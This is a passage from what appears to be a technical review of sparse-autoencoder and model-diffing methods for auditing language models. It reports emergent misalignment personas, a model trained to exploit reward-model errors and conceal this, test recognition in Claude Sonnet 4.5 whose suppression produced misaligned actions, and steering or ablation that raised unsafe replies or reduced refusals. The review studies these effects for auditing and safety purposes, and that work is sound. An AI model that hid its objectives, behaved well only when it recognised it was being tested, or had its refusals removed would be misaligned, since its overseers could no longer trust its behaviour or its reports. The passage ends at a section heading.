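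Training on bad advice seems to weaken the model's helpful assistant persona as well as strengthen a toxic one. An investigator who found only the toxic persona would know how to suppress it, but would not know that restoring the assistant persona was also an option.

### Replications on open models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, partly replicated the first study on chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using dictionaries of 131,072 latents. They subtracted the original model's average activation vector at the last token before the reply from the misaligned model's, and kept the 200 latents whose decoder directions were closest to this difference. These included latents for villains, sarcasm and psychological manipulation. Setting ten selected latents to zero in one layer made misaligned answers much less common but did not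 eliminate them.

To the researchers' surprise, the selected latents in Llama also rose after fine-tuning on *good* medical advice, though by less. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original therefore mixes the effect of bad advice with the effect of fine-tuning on medical advice of any kind. If a latent rises by 0.5 after bad advice and by 0.4 after good advice, only 0.1 of the increase is due to the advice being bad.

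Vetter and colleagues removed this confound by comparing two fine-tuned versions of each model, one trained on good answers and one on subtly harmful answers in the same subject. The subjects were medicine, law and security, with 5,400 examples each. They averaged the activations over the same 44 prompts that OpenAI used. For each subject, they then read the labels of the 200 latents with the largest increase and the 200 with the largest decrease. Most of these latents related to the structure of prompts or conversations, not to misalignment. They chose 25 to 39 promising latents in each model and steered with them.

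| Model | Latents steered | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

The steering rates were measured at strengths that made no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The latent that produced the 62% rate fires on attempts to put an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode, much like OpenAI's toxic persona latent. Three of the four effective Llama latents had also appeared in Arditi and Chen's work. Both teams used the same Llama dictionary, so the overlap shows that two ways of ranking latents agree, but not that a newly trained dictionary would contain the same ones.

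Again, how far a latent had risen did not predict how well it steered. For three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random latents from the top 200. At their best steering strengths, the random latents caused misalignment in 0.06% to 0.20% of answers on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents chosen by label. Labels are unreliable when used alone to search a whole dictionary, but they seem to work much better once a comparison of two models has narrowed the list to a few hundred latents.

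The replication also supports the finding about weakened latents. Turning up a latent for claims about the assistant's role lowered Llama's misalignment rate after training on bad medical advice from 23% to 1.7%. A latent for polite expressions of uncertainty lowered Gemma 2's from 28% to 1.3%. The latents best at causing misalignment were not reliably the best at removing it, and in Qwen and Gemma 2 the top ones did not remove it consistently across subjects. The rates come from a single random seed and 30 answers to each of eight questions, graded by GPT-4o mini, so small differences between them mean little.

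### Tracing the latents to web text

Vetter and colleagues then asked what sort of text the persona latents come from. They call this data attribution, but it is unrelated to the gradient method of the same name. They took a million web pages spread evenly over 24 topics and averaged each latent's activation over every page. They then read the 1,000 highest-scoring pages for each of 23 latents that cause misalignment. Some latents activated most on pages about fictional villains, or about domination and abuse. The sarcasm latents activated on text with a mocking tone, whatever the topic in almost all cases. The developers of the four models have not published their training data, so these pages show what kind of text activates the latents but may not be what the models learned them from.

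If the models learned to imitate villains from such text, training them on more of it might make them act like villains. To test this for three of the latents, the researchers had a language model write a suitable question for each page and clean up the page to serve as the answer, keeping its content and tone. Fine-tuning on these question-answer pairs mostly made the models incoherent. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

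They also had GPT-4o mini write a new question and answer based on each page. Training on these pairs raised misalignment to 10.4% in Gemma 3, with 9.6% of answers incoherent. Gemma 2, trained on pairs based on the pages for *Gemma 3's* latent, reached 10.8%, with 5% incoherent. The content of the pages made a difference, because pairs based on random pages gave Gemma 3 a rate of 4.0% at the same setting where the selected pages gave 10.4%. But the selection didn't depend only on the latents, because language models had also scored the pages for quality and misalignment before the researchers kept the best 1,000.

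These results fit an earlier finding at OpenAI. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed answers and code written by people, the model became misaligned only as it became incoherent, and the toxic persona latent stayed mostly inactive. Neither study shows whether emergent misalignment depends on the format of a question and a direct answer or on something about how language models write. Language models wrote the data that caused emergent misalignment in these experiments, and a developer would not have found it by searching for villainous web pages.

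### Crosscoders

All of these studies used a dictionary trained on one model to read another. If fine-tuning has added a concept that the first model lacked, the dictionary probably has no latent for it. A *crosscoder*, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for both models together. Its encoder reads the activations of both models on the same token and gives each latent a single activation fᵢ. Each latent then has two decoder directions, uᵢ for the base model and vᵢ for the chat model, which rebuild the two activation vectors x and y:

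x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ uᵢ

ŷ = c′ + Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ

The original version adds the penalty λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖) to the two reconstruction errors. If a concept exists only in the chat model, uᵢ is of no use and should shrink to zero. The lengths of the two directions therefore give a score for how specific the latent is to the chat model:

sᵢ = ½ (1 + (‖vᵢ‖ − ‖uᵢ‖) / max(‖vᵢ‖, ‖uᵢ‖))

A latent scores 0 if only the base model uses it, 0.5 if both models use it equally, and 1 if only the chat model uses it. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) count latents that score at least 0.9 as chat-only. An investigator looking for what chat training added could start with these latents.

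### Latents that only look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways the penalty can give a concept a score of 1 even though both models have it.

The first is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept has strength 0.4 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and λ is 0.2. Training minimizes the loss by shortening each model's contribution by λ/2, or 0.1. That leaves 0.3 for the chat model and nothing for the base model, so the latent scores 1. Without the shrinkage, it would score 0.875 and not count as chat-only.

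In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two separate latents. Suppose the concept has strength 1 in both models. A shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with one direction of length 1, have a penalty of 1 each, so the total is also 2. Training therefore does not favor the shared latent, and a chat-only latent that appears to be a new concept may be an exact copy of an old one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions, in a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B.

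Their test for false chat-only latents, called *Latent Scaling*, ignores the base direction that the crosscoder learned. It takes the chat direction and finds the multiple of the latent's contribution that best fits the base model's actual activations over many tokens:

β = Σ fᵢ (vᵢ · x) / (‖vᵢ‖² Σ fᵢ²)

The sums run over tokens. The same calculation on the chat model's activations y gives a second β. The base β divided by the chat β should be near 0 for a truly new concept and near 1 for one that both models share equally. In the shrinkage example, with fᵢ at 1, the base and chat values are 0.1/0.3 and 0.4/0.3, and their ratio is 0.25, the concept's true relative strength.

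To identify which fault is responsible, they compute the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and for its error, the part it misses. A shrunken concept appears in the base model's error, while a decoupled one appears in its reconstruction, where other latents supply it. A latent counts as chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

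Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the original type of crosscoder failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder without the penalty, using BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of text. This training no longer pushes useful base directions towards zero. It also discourages duplicate latents, because two copies of a concept use two of the limited activations where a shared latent uses one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only latents passed the test.

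One experiment tested the effect on behaviour by adding the chat model's contributions from selected latents to the base model's activations, then running the result through the rest of the chat model. Among the 3,176 highest-scoring latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of a reply, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the top half did better than the bottom half only when the latents were ranked by Latent Scaling instead.

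Several of the remaining chat-only latents are relevant to safety. One fires on requests for harmful instructions. Another fires on prejudiced remarks but not on a question about building a bomb, so the model seems to have separate triggers for refusing. A third fires when the user states something false, so it would be a natural candidate in a search for sycophancy. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the markers that separate turns in a conversation, as OpenAI's assistant persona latent does.

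Even a corrected crosscoder misses much of the difference between the base and chat models. Over full replies, its reconstruction error carried at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as its latents did. It also cannot be used to distinguish a new concept from an old one that is now active in new contexts. If a villain persona existed in the base model but fine-tuning made it active on ordinary questions, it might well be classified as new. The experiments covered only the middle layers of fairly small models, and it is unknown how the results depend on the dictionary's width.

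### When a comparison fails

Model diffing requires an earlier model that is free of the problem. Outside investigators often have only the released model, in which case latent attribution is more practical. The earlier model also has to be similar enough to the later one for the harmful change to stand out. OpenAI's fine-tuning was brief and narrow, and Wang and colleagues point out that the misbehaviour was probably among the largest changes it made. The full training that turns a base model into a chatbot changes far more, so a dangerous change could rank well below thousands of harmless ones.

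The comparison can miss concepts that the SAE's dictionary lacks. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on the base model because they expected the important concepts to form there. Such an SAE can show existing concepts becoming more or less active, but a concept created by fine-tuning would mostly end up in the reconstruction error. The finding that emergent misalignment works through existing personas is therefore partly a result of the method. The steering results show that those personas are enough to cause misalignment, but they don't rule out other additions from fine-tuning. Bricken and colleagues proposed continuing to train the SAE on the fine-tuned model and looking for the latents that change most, which could reveal new concepts.

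The comparison also depends on the choice of prompts. If a backdoor responds only to a secret phrase, its latents will stay inactive in both models unless the prompts include that phrase.

Comparing a model before and after training may miss a problem that the model already had. OpenAI trained an internal version of GPT-4o to answer every request, without the usual safety training. Before further fine-tuning, 7% of its answers to the 44 prompts were misaligned, and about half of those recommended suicide to users who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their lives. Fine-tuning this model on correct answers left the rate about the same or lowered it. If the rate stays the same, the latents behind these answers have probably changed little, so the comparison would exclude them along with other latents that changed little, such as those for punctuation.

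## Training or choosing a dictionary for one subject

Most of the methods described so far search a dictionary trained on general text, which may have no latent for a rare concept. One remedy is to widen the dictionary. Another, which takes less compute, is to train an SAE on text in which the concept is common. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that an SAE trained on broad data uses its fixed number of latents on the most frequent patterns, leaving little capacity for fine distinctions within a field.

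The frequency threshold gives a rough estimate of how much smaller the dictionary can be. If an investigator can collect text in which a concept appears once in 10,000 tokens instead of once in a billion, about 10,000 live latents should be enough. This assumes that the threshold depends on the SAE's training text rather than the language model's. Templeton and colleagues could not determine whether it does.

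### Adapting a general SAE

An investigator with a general SAE for a model and a few million tokens of text about one subject can fine-tune the general SAE on that text or train a small SAE on it from scratch. Another option is to leave the general SAE unchanged and train a small add-on SAE to reconstruct only the general SAE's error on the subject text, x − x̂. The sum of the two outputs is the full reconstruction. Because the general SAE already handles verbs and punctuation, the add-on can use its latents for what is particular to the subject.

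Researchers compared these options in 2024 on Gemma 2B, using textbooks in subjects such as high-school biology and college mathematics. Fine-tuning and training from scratch preserved the model's predictions slightly better than the add-on did. But fine-tuning produced hardly any new latents, because the encoder vectors barely moved. Each latent fired on much the same text as before and would have received the same label. The add-on's latents fired least often on ordinary web text and were the least similar to those of the general SAE. In a blind test, two people also rated the add-on's latents as more specific to the subject than those of the SAE trained from scratch. The add-on therefore looks best for finding concepts that a general dictionary missed, although the evidence comes from one model and a few school subjects.

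Researchers can also mix extra text on the subject into the general training data. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes doing this with biology text for classifiers that detect prompts about biological weapons. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* cites findings by Bricken and colleagues that adding synthetic text about such weapons gave the SAE more latents on the subject and improved the classifiers.

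### Finding the training text

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, start with a small sample of text on the subject, called the seed, and search a general corpus for similar documents. They then fine-tune a general SAE on what they find. They tried three ways of ranking documents:

- BM25 counts the words a document shares with the seed and gives rare words more weight.
- Dense retrieval turns the document and the seed into vectors and compares them by cosine similarity.
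- TracIn takes the gradients of the SAE's loss on the document and on the seed. A high dot product means that training on the document should also reduce the loss on the seed. This is slow, so they used it only to re-rank the top results of the other two.

In one experiment, researchers used 9,200 tokens from physics papers as a seed to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text, then fine-tuned a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B on that text. At the same L0, this dictionary preserved the model's predictions on physics papers better than one fine-tuned on the whole corpus. Dense retrieval worked better than BM25, especially on physics questions written as instructions, a format the seed did not contain. Re-ranking the retrieved text with TracIn helped only slightly.

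They tested whether the dictionary had gained rare concepts by measuring how many rare physics words it covered. A word counted as covered if it was among the ten tokens that some latent promotes most. The specialised dictionary covered far more of these words. This result and the finding that fine-tuning adds hardly any new latents could both be true, because the word count depends only on decoder directions. A latent might start to promote rare physics terms while its encoder still responds to the same text.

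Retrieval can only concentrate examples that already exist. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens occurs ten times in 10 billion tokens of web text. If a search found all ten and put them in a set of 13.9 million tokens, the concept would appear once in 1.4 million tokens, about 700 times as often as before. By the frequency threshold, that is still far too rare for a dictionary of 16,384 latents.

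Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether specialised dictionaries help remove an unwanted cue. They used a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses by their biographies. Because it was trained only on male professors and female nurses, it had mostly learned to detect gender. On a balanced set, its accuracy was 24% in the worst of the four combinations of profession and gender. They then ablated latents related to gender, using either general dictionaries or ones fine-tuned on 8 million tokens retrieved with five biographies. They repeated the test with general dictionaries cut to an eighth of their width, to imitate ones that lack many relevant latents.

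| Dictionaries | Worst-group accuracy after ablation | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Cut, then specialised | 78.8% | 88.5% |

At full width, retraining the classifier almost eliminated the advantage of the specialised dictionaries. The large gain for the cut dictionaries is better evidence that fine-tuning can make up for missing latents. However, gender is not a rare concept, and the researchers chose which latents to ablate using balanced labels, which an investigator often would not have.

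### A loss that favours rare examples

Even within a subject, minimising the average loss favours common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried a *tilted* loss, which gives more weight to the examples that the SAE reconstructs worst. For N examples with losses L₁ to L_N, it is

L̃ = (1/t) ln((1/N) Σᵢ e^(t Lᵢ))

The tilted loss approaches the average loss as t approaches zero, and the largest loss in the batch as t grows. Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5. The average is 1.04. With t at 1, the tilted loss is 1.43, and the worst example has 36% of the weight in the gradient instead of 1%. With t at 10, the tilted loss is 4.54, and that example has almost all the weight.

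In a test on a tiny model trained on children's stories, with t set to a billion, the tilted loss slightly raised the average error but lowered the error on rare words. In the physics experiment, the specialised dictionary covered a larger share of rare words when trained with the tilt, and its labels better predicted when latents fire. Without the tilt, its labels were no better than those of the dictionary fine-tuned on the whole corpus. Tilted training tends to produce broader latents, so Muhamed and colleagues recommend it for detecting rare concepts and ordinary training for precise control. A loss dominated by the worst example would probably also respond strongly to garbled text, which is hard to reconstruct but of no interest.

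### Why chat behaviour needs chat text

Web pages rarely contain a user's request followed by an assistant's reply, so an SAE trained on them may not learn latents for how a chatbot handles requests. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, researchers trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. One used text from the Pile, a large general collection, and the other used chatbot conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

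The comparison between the chat-trained and web-trained SAEs used the model's *refusal direction*. This is the model's average activation vector at the end of harmful requests minus the average at the end of harmless ones. A useful dictionary should rebuild this direction from a few latents. One latent from the chat-trained SAE rebuilt it at least as well as 32 from the web-trained SAE. That latent fires at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The web-trained SAE's closest latent seems to represent harm in general and often fires on words such as "bomb".

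Removing the chat latent's direction from the activations reduced refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. The web latent was less effective. The researchers measured only refusals on 100 harmful instructions and did not check for wider damage to the model's abilities.

The training text mattered more than the model version. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chats reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's own activations on web text. Since the two original SAEs were trained on activations from the same language model, this result also suggests that the frequency threshold depends at least partly on the SAE's training text. The researchers trained only one SAE for each combination of model version and training text, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

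In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested training SAEs on chat text for a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. The chat-model SAEs in the first Gemma Scope collection had been trained on web text formatted as user prompts. Fine-tuning SAEs on real chats with replies made single latents noticeably better at detecting harmful intent, but closed only about half of the gap between them and a linear probe. Training SAEs from scratch on chats gave about the same result.

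They also added the harmful and harmless prompts from the detection task to the fine-tuning text, which made no significant difference. This counts somewhat against the idea that more examples of a concern will produce a better latent for it, though harmful requests may already have been common enough in the chats. Randomly resetting some latents before fine-tuning, to free them for new concepts, did not help detection either, and labels for the resulting dictionaries scored worse.

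Google also fine-tuned SAEs for *Gemma Scope 2*. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and another public dataset, had the Gemma 3 models write the replies, and fine-tuned the base models' SAEs on these conversations. The SAEs therefore learned from Gemma's own replies, whereas those in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from many different models. According to McDougall and colleagues, starting from the base SAEs made training faster and kept the number of active latents more stable. Researchers can also compare each latent directly with its counterpart in the base SAE, though a latent that starts as a copy may keep its old meaning.

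### Safe-SAIL

An investigator who has trained several SAEs on a subject has to choose one, and labelling them all to find the best would be expensive. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) propose predicting the number of relevant latents in each SAE before labelling any. They trained SAEs for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, on questions and answers about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism.

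The prediction uses 10,000 pairs of prompts. A language model rewrites each original prompt to remove one concept and change as little else as possible. For example, a description of a shooting game in which "terrorist organizations" have taken over a camp becomes one about "enemy forces". Each latent's score is the share of pairs in which it fires on the original but not on the rewrite:

sₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ Cₖᵢ (1 − Dₖᵢ)

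Here n is the number of pairs, Cₖᵢ is 1 if latent k fires on the original in pair i and 0 otherwise, and Dₖᵢ is the same for the rewrite. A verb latent that fires on every prompt scores 0. A latent that fires on 40 of 100 originals, and on the rewrites of 8 of those 40, scores 0.32. Weng and colleagues rate an SAE by how many of its latents score above 0.25 and by the average score of all its latents.

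They compared six SAEs for layer 17, each with 20,480 latents. The SAEs differed in k (the number of latents active on each token) and in whether their input was the MLP output or the residual stream.

| Site and k | Reconstruction error | Latents scoring above 0.25 | Safety latents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| MLP, 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| Residual stream, 200 | 0.0858 | 120 | 505 |
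| MLP, 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| MLP, 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| MLP, 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |

Ranking the SAEs by the number of latents scoring above 0.25 predicted their order, except for one swapped pair. Choosing by reconstruction error would have meant picking the SAE with no safety latents. With 2,000 active latents and 2,048 dimensions, reconstruction is nearly trivial. Weng and colleagues suggest that safety concepts occupy a small part of the activation space, and that fewer latents end up there as the directions spread out more evenly.

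This test makes the prediction look better than it is, because the safety latents also had to pass a filter based on such pairs. At least 75% of the prompts that activated a latent had to be originals, and the latent had to fire on more than 20% of the originals in its category. All six SAEs used the same training text, so the experiment does not show whether specialised text produces more safety latents than general text.

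Weng and colleagues simplified the simulation test to reduce the computation needed to check labels. They split each passage into eight segments, and the scoring model predicts only whether the latent fires in each segment, rather than its activation on every token. This cut the text the model had to generate by about 55%, and the scores had a correlation of 0.8 with those from the token-level test. The filter probably saves more computation, since only about 6% of latents in the best SAE were safety-related.

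The final collection has labels for 1,758 latents across five layers. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the best labels, with an average correlation of 0.33 between predicted and true activations. The average was 0.29 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.19 for QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model. Weng and colleagues treat a label as understandable if its correlation is above 0.2, which is a low threshold because a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variance.

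In one experiment, researchers asked the model about 20 pornographic websites. Three latents were generally active when the model recognised a site, but they barely fired on OnlyFans, even though the model was confident that it was an adult site. On invented addresses that resembled pornographic ones, the latent for sexual content was mostly inactive, while the other two responded to patterns in the address. All three had labels about adult content, so the labels alone would not have revealed this difference.

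The steering results were mixed. Turning up one pornography latent raised the share of unsafe replies from 22% to 74%, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 50% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A profanity latent worked better, raising the share of unsafe replies to abusive English prompts from 0% to 84% with an MMLU score of 44%.

### Limits of a narrow dictionary

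An investigator can only collect text on concerns they have already thought of. The collection from Weng and colleagues does not cover deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real goals, or models that copy themselves. Someone building a dictionary to study insecure code would probably not include quotations from villains, although these strongly activate the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o. Investigators can avoid this problem by choosing text by setting instead of by concern. The chat-trained SAE for Qwen gained a refusal latent from ordinary conversations. An investigator could similarly train an SAE on everything a model writes as a coding agent, without deciding in advance what might go wrong.

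Real examples of some concerns are so rare that a language model would have to write most of them, and the SAE may then learn that model's style. Muhamed and colleagues saw a related problem with real text when they trained repeatedly on the physics seed. Results improved on similar papers but worsened on questions in another format. They conclude that the SAE can overfit to the structure of the seed. Retrieving varied real text reduces the risk of overfitting, and testing on a different format can reveal whether it has happened.

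A latent can also look much more specific in specialised text than it is. Suppose it fires on 80% of passages about nerve agents and 1% of all others. If one passage in ten is about nerve agents, about 90% of the passages that activate it are relevant. If only one passage in a million is about nerve agents, about one in 12,500 of the passages that activate it is relevant. The investigator can check for this by running the finished SAE on general text. Weng and colleagues did something similar by drawing 65% of their labelling prompts from the Pile.

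A specialised SAE works less well than a general one on general text. On the Pile, the chat-trained SAE for Qwen explained 74% of the variance with 71 active latents per token, while the web-trained one explained 81% with 63. Some of the specialised SAE's latents may therefore fire on general text only because the dictionary has no better match. An add-on SAE should have less of this problem, because the general SAE still reconstructs the ordinary part of each activation.

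## Use in audits of large models

Most of the searches described so far began with known behaviour. OpenAI, for example, knew that its fine-tuned models gave malicious answers and wanted to know why. In an audit, investigators examine a model, usually before release, for problems nobody has pointed out to them. Narrowing millions of latents to a few hundred helps in an audit only if those few hundred reveal a new problem.

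The value of a published finding depends on whether the investigators knew what they were looking for, whether they fixed the rule for choosing latents before they saw the results, and whether a method that doesn't use those latents gives the same result. Investigators who search for a named concern can find only that concern, while those who search without one are free to make up an explanation for whichever latents come up.

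### A model with a planted objective

When a search of an ordinary model finds nothing, investigators can't tell whether the model is harmless or the search failed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then ran a blind audit in which the investigators weren't told what it was. Because the researchers knew the objective, they could recognise a failed search.

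The planted objective concerns reward models. Developers often train a chatbot by having a second model, the reward model, score its replies, and the chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired this objective. The variant was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper, which lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These range from a harmless liking for recipes with chocolate to a harmful aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an investigator has to discover that the model knows its odd habits exploit errors in reward models, and noticing a habit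 such as adding chocolate to recipes is not enough.

Auditing this model can be easy for someone with access to its training text. AI agents that could search the pretraining documents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented Oxford paper almost immediately, without looking inside the model. Agents that could also search the later fine-tuning data did worse, because they spent most of their time searching that data. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in earlier audits of this model depended crucially on access to the training data.

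Audits that used latents depended on the same documents. Bricken and colleagues also used AI agents as auditors. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but they failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford paper. That second SAE had no clear latent for reward-model bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE used in this way is essentially a complicated search engine for the incriminating text. A developer can train an SAE on the same documents as the model, but the SAE might still have no latent for an objective that the model learned by combining information from many documents, none of which states it.

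Another version of the published audit used an SAE trained only on generic text. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no information about the published audit. Its reports cited latents for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but no latent for the idea that connects those habits. Access to the SAE did not reliably improve the agents' success rate, whether or not they could also search the training data. This result covers only one objective in one model, but it is informative because the right answer was known beforehand.

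### Test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing a model, Anthropic puts it in invented situations where it has a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved very well in these tests, but it often said that the situation looked like a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, asks whether the good behaviour depended on the model recognising the tests, including when it didn't say so.

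The researchers chose latents by model diffing. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot of the model, taken during post-training, and checked that it also worked on other snapshots. They then ranked latents by how much their average activation had risen between an early snapshot and the final model. The table shows where five latents ranked on four sets of tests. A dash means the latent was not in the top ten.

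| Latent | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

The researchers took the first four as signs that the model recognised tests. For the honeypots, they measured activations only on the prompts, so the latents could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about testing.

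The ranking did not rely on any expectation of which latents would appear, so the high positions of the latents for fakery are striking. But the four latents fill only ten of the 40 places in these lists, and many of the others are about formatting or code. People picked the four by their meaning, after rewriting the automatic labels for all of them. The sexual roleplay latent topped one list but was not used in the later experiments.

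In those experiments, the researchers turned down 14 directions one at a time: the four latents, six more that they had found by less systematic means, and four contrast vectors made without an SAE. One contrast vector was the model's activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus its activation at the end of the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". Without intervention, the model wrote that it was in a test on more than 80% of 100 honeypot prompts and never did anything misaligned, such as deleting evidence. Turning down any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common. Turning down some of them also led to misaligned actions, on at most 8% or 9% of the prompts. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions on about 11% without any intervention.

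As a control, the researchers steered the model along ten random latents at the same strength. This reduced the remarks less than steering along the chosen latents did, and it caused no misaligned actions. If they ran all 100 prompts with each random latent, the 1,000 runs had a 95% chance of showing at least one misaligned action even at a true rate of 0.3%. The control therefore rules out that any strong steering would have had the same effect. The comparison slightly favors the chosen latents, because the researchers had tuned the strength by trial and error to get the largest visible effects without garbling the replies. The control also cannot rule out that the chosen latents represent something about ethics as well as fakery. Anthropic thought this less likely, since neither the texts that activate the latents nor the contrast prompts mention good or bad conduct.

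The effect varied between sets of tests. On 50 research-sabotage prompts, the interventions led to one or a few misaligned actions, and on the financial-crimes prompts they led to none. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, turning down the latent for fake or suspicious content had a larger effect than turning down random latents. In one of these conversations, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "Do Not Use", while writing that this violated the policy. In most of the failures, the model likewise went along with a bad situation rather than pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its principles.

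These experiments don't show how much the latents matter without steering. To find out, the researchers checked whether the four latents predicted which of 1,000 replies from an earlier snapshot would be misaligned. Among replies that didn't mention testing, the latents predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly.

A method without an SAE supports part of the finding. For each possible next token, the researchers took Claude Sonnet 4.5's logit and added a multiple of its difference from the older model's:

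amplified logit = new + α (new − old)

A positive α exaggerates whatever changed between the two models. The amplified model pointed out tests more often, and often earlier in the reply. This is good evidence that test recognition had grown. There is weaker evidence that this recognition was reducing misbehaviour, because the interventions used to show it had small and uneven effects.

In the same comparison, no latents for deception or secrecy were among those that had changed most. Anthropic considers this mild evidence against strategic deception but warns that the experiments are "far from airtight". A deception latent whose activity had stayed the same would not have appeared in the ranking.

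### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE can describe an activation only with the latents it has learned. The *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026 describes it in a few short paragraphs of text instead. One language model, the verbalizer, reads an activation vector and writes an explanation. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the vector. Both start as copies of the model under study, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one where the activation was recorded. Training works as follows:

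1. Cut pieces of text at random points and record the activation at the last token. Have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a model would be keeping track of at that point. Fine-tune the verbalizer to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.
2. Give the verbalizer new activations, each in place of a token's usual input vector, and let it write explanations.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each explanation into a vector, and measure the squared distance to the original.
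4. Adjust the reconstructor to shrink this distance. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favour explanations that led to small distances, with a penalty that helps to keep its writing readable.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

An NLA's score is the share of the variance in the activations that its reconstructions account for. The first step typically brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. In early experiments without the first step, some verbalizers gradually began to produce garbled text while their scores rose.

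This training does not reward explanations for being true, or even for meaning what they appear to mean, so the two models could in principle learn a code that human readers would not recognize. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The score dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

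### Invented details

The explanations still contain many false claims. For a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit, one explanation quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. For a passage on Korean history, another named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. General statements about the subject were right more often than names and quotations, and the false claims were usually related to the subject. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

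The researchers therefore read explanations for their themes and give more weight to a claim that recurs on several neighbouring tokens. They found that recurring claims are more likely to be true. When they deleted one claim at a time, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

All of these tests concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. Auditors want claims about the model's internal state, such as that it suspects a trap, and these can't be checked in the same way. The verbalizer is a large language model, so it might infer more than the activation contains. SAE latents are less exposed to this problem because each is a simple function of the activation, though the labels people give them can be just as wrong.

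NLAs also take a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens.

### A second attempt at the planted objective

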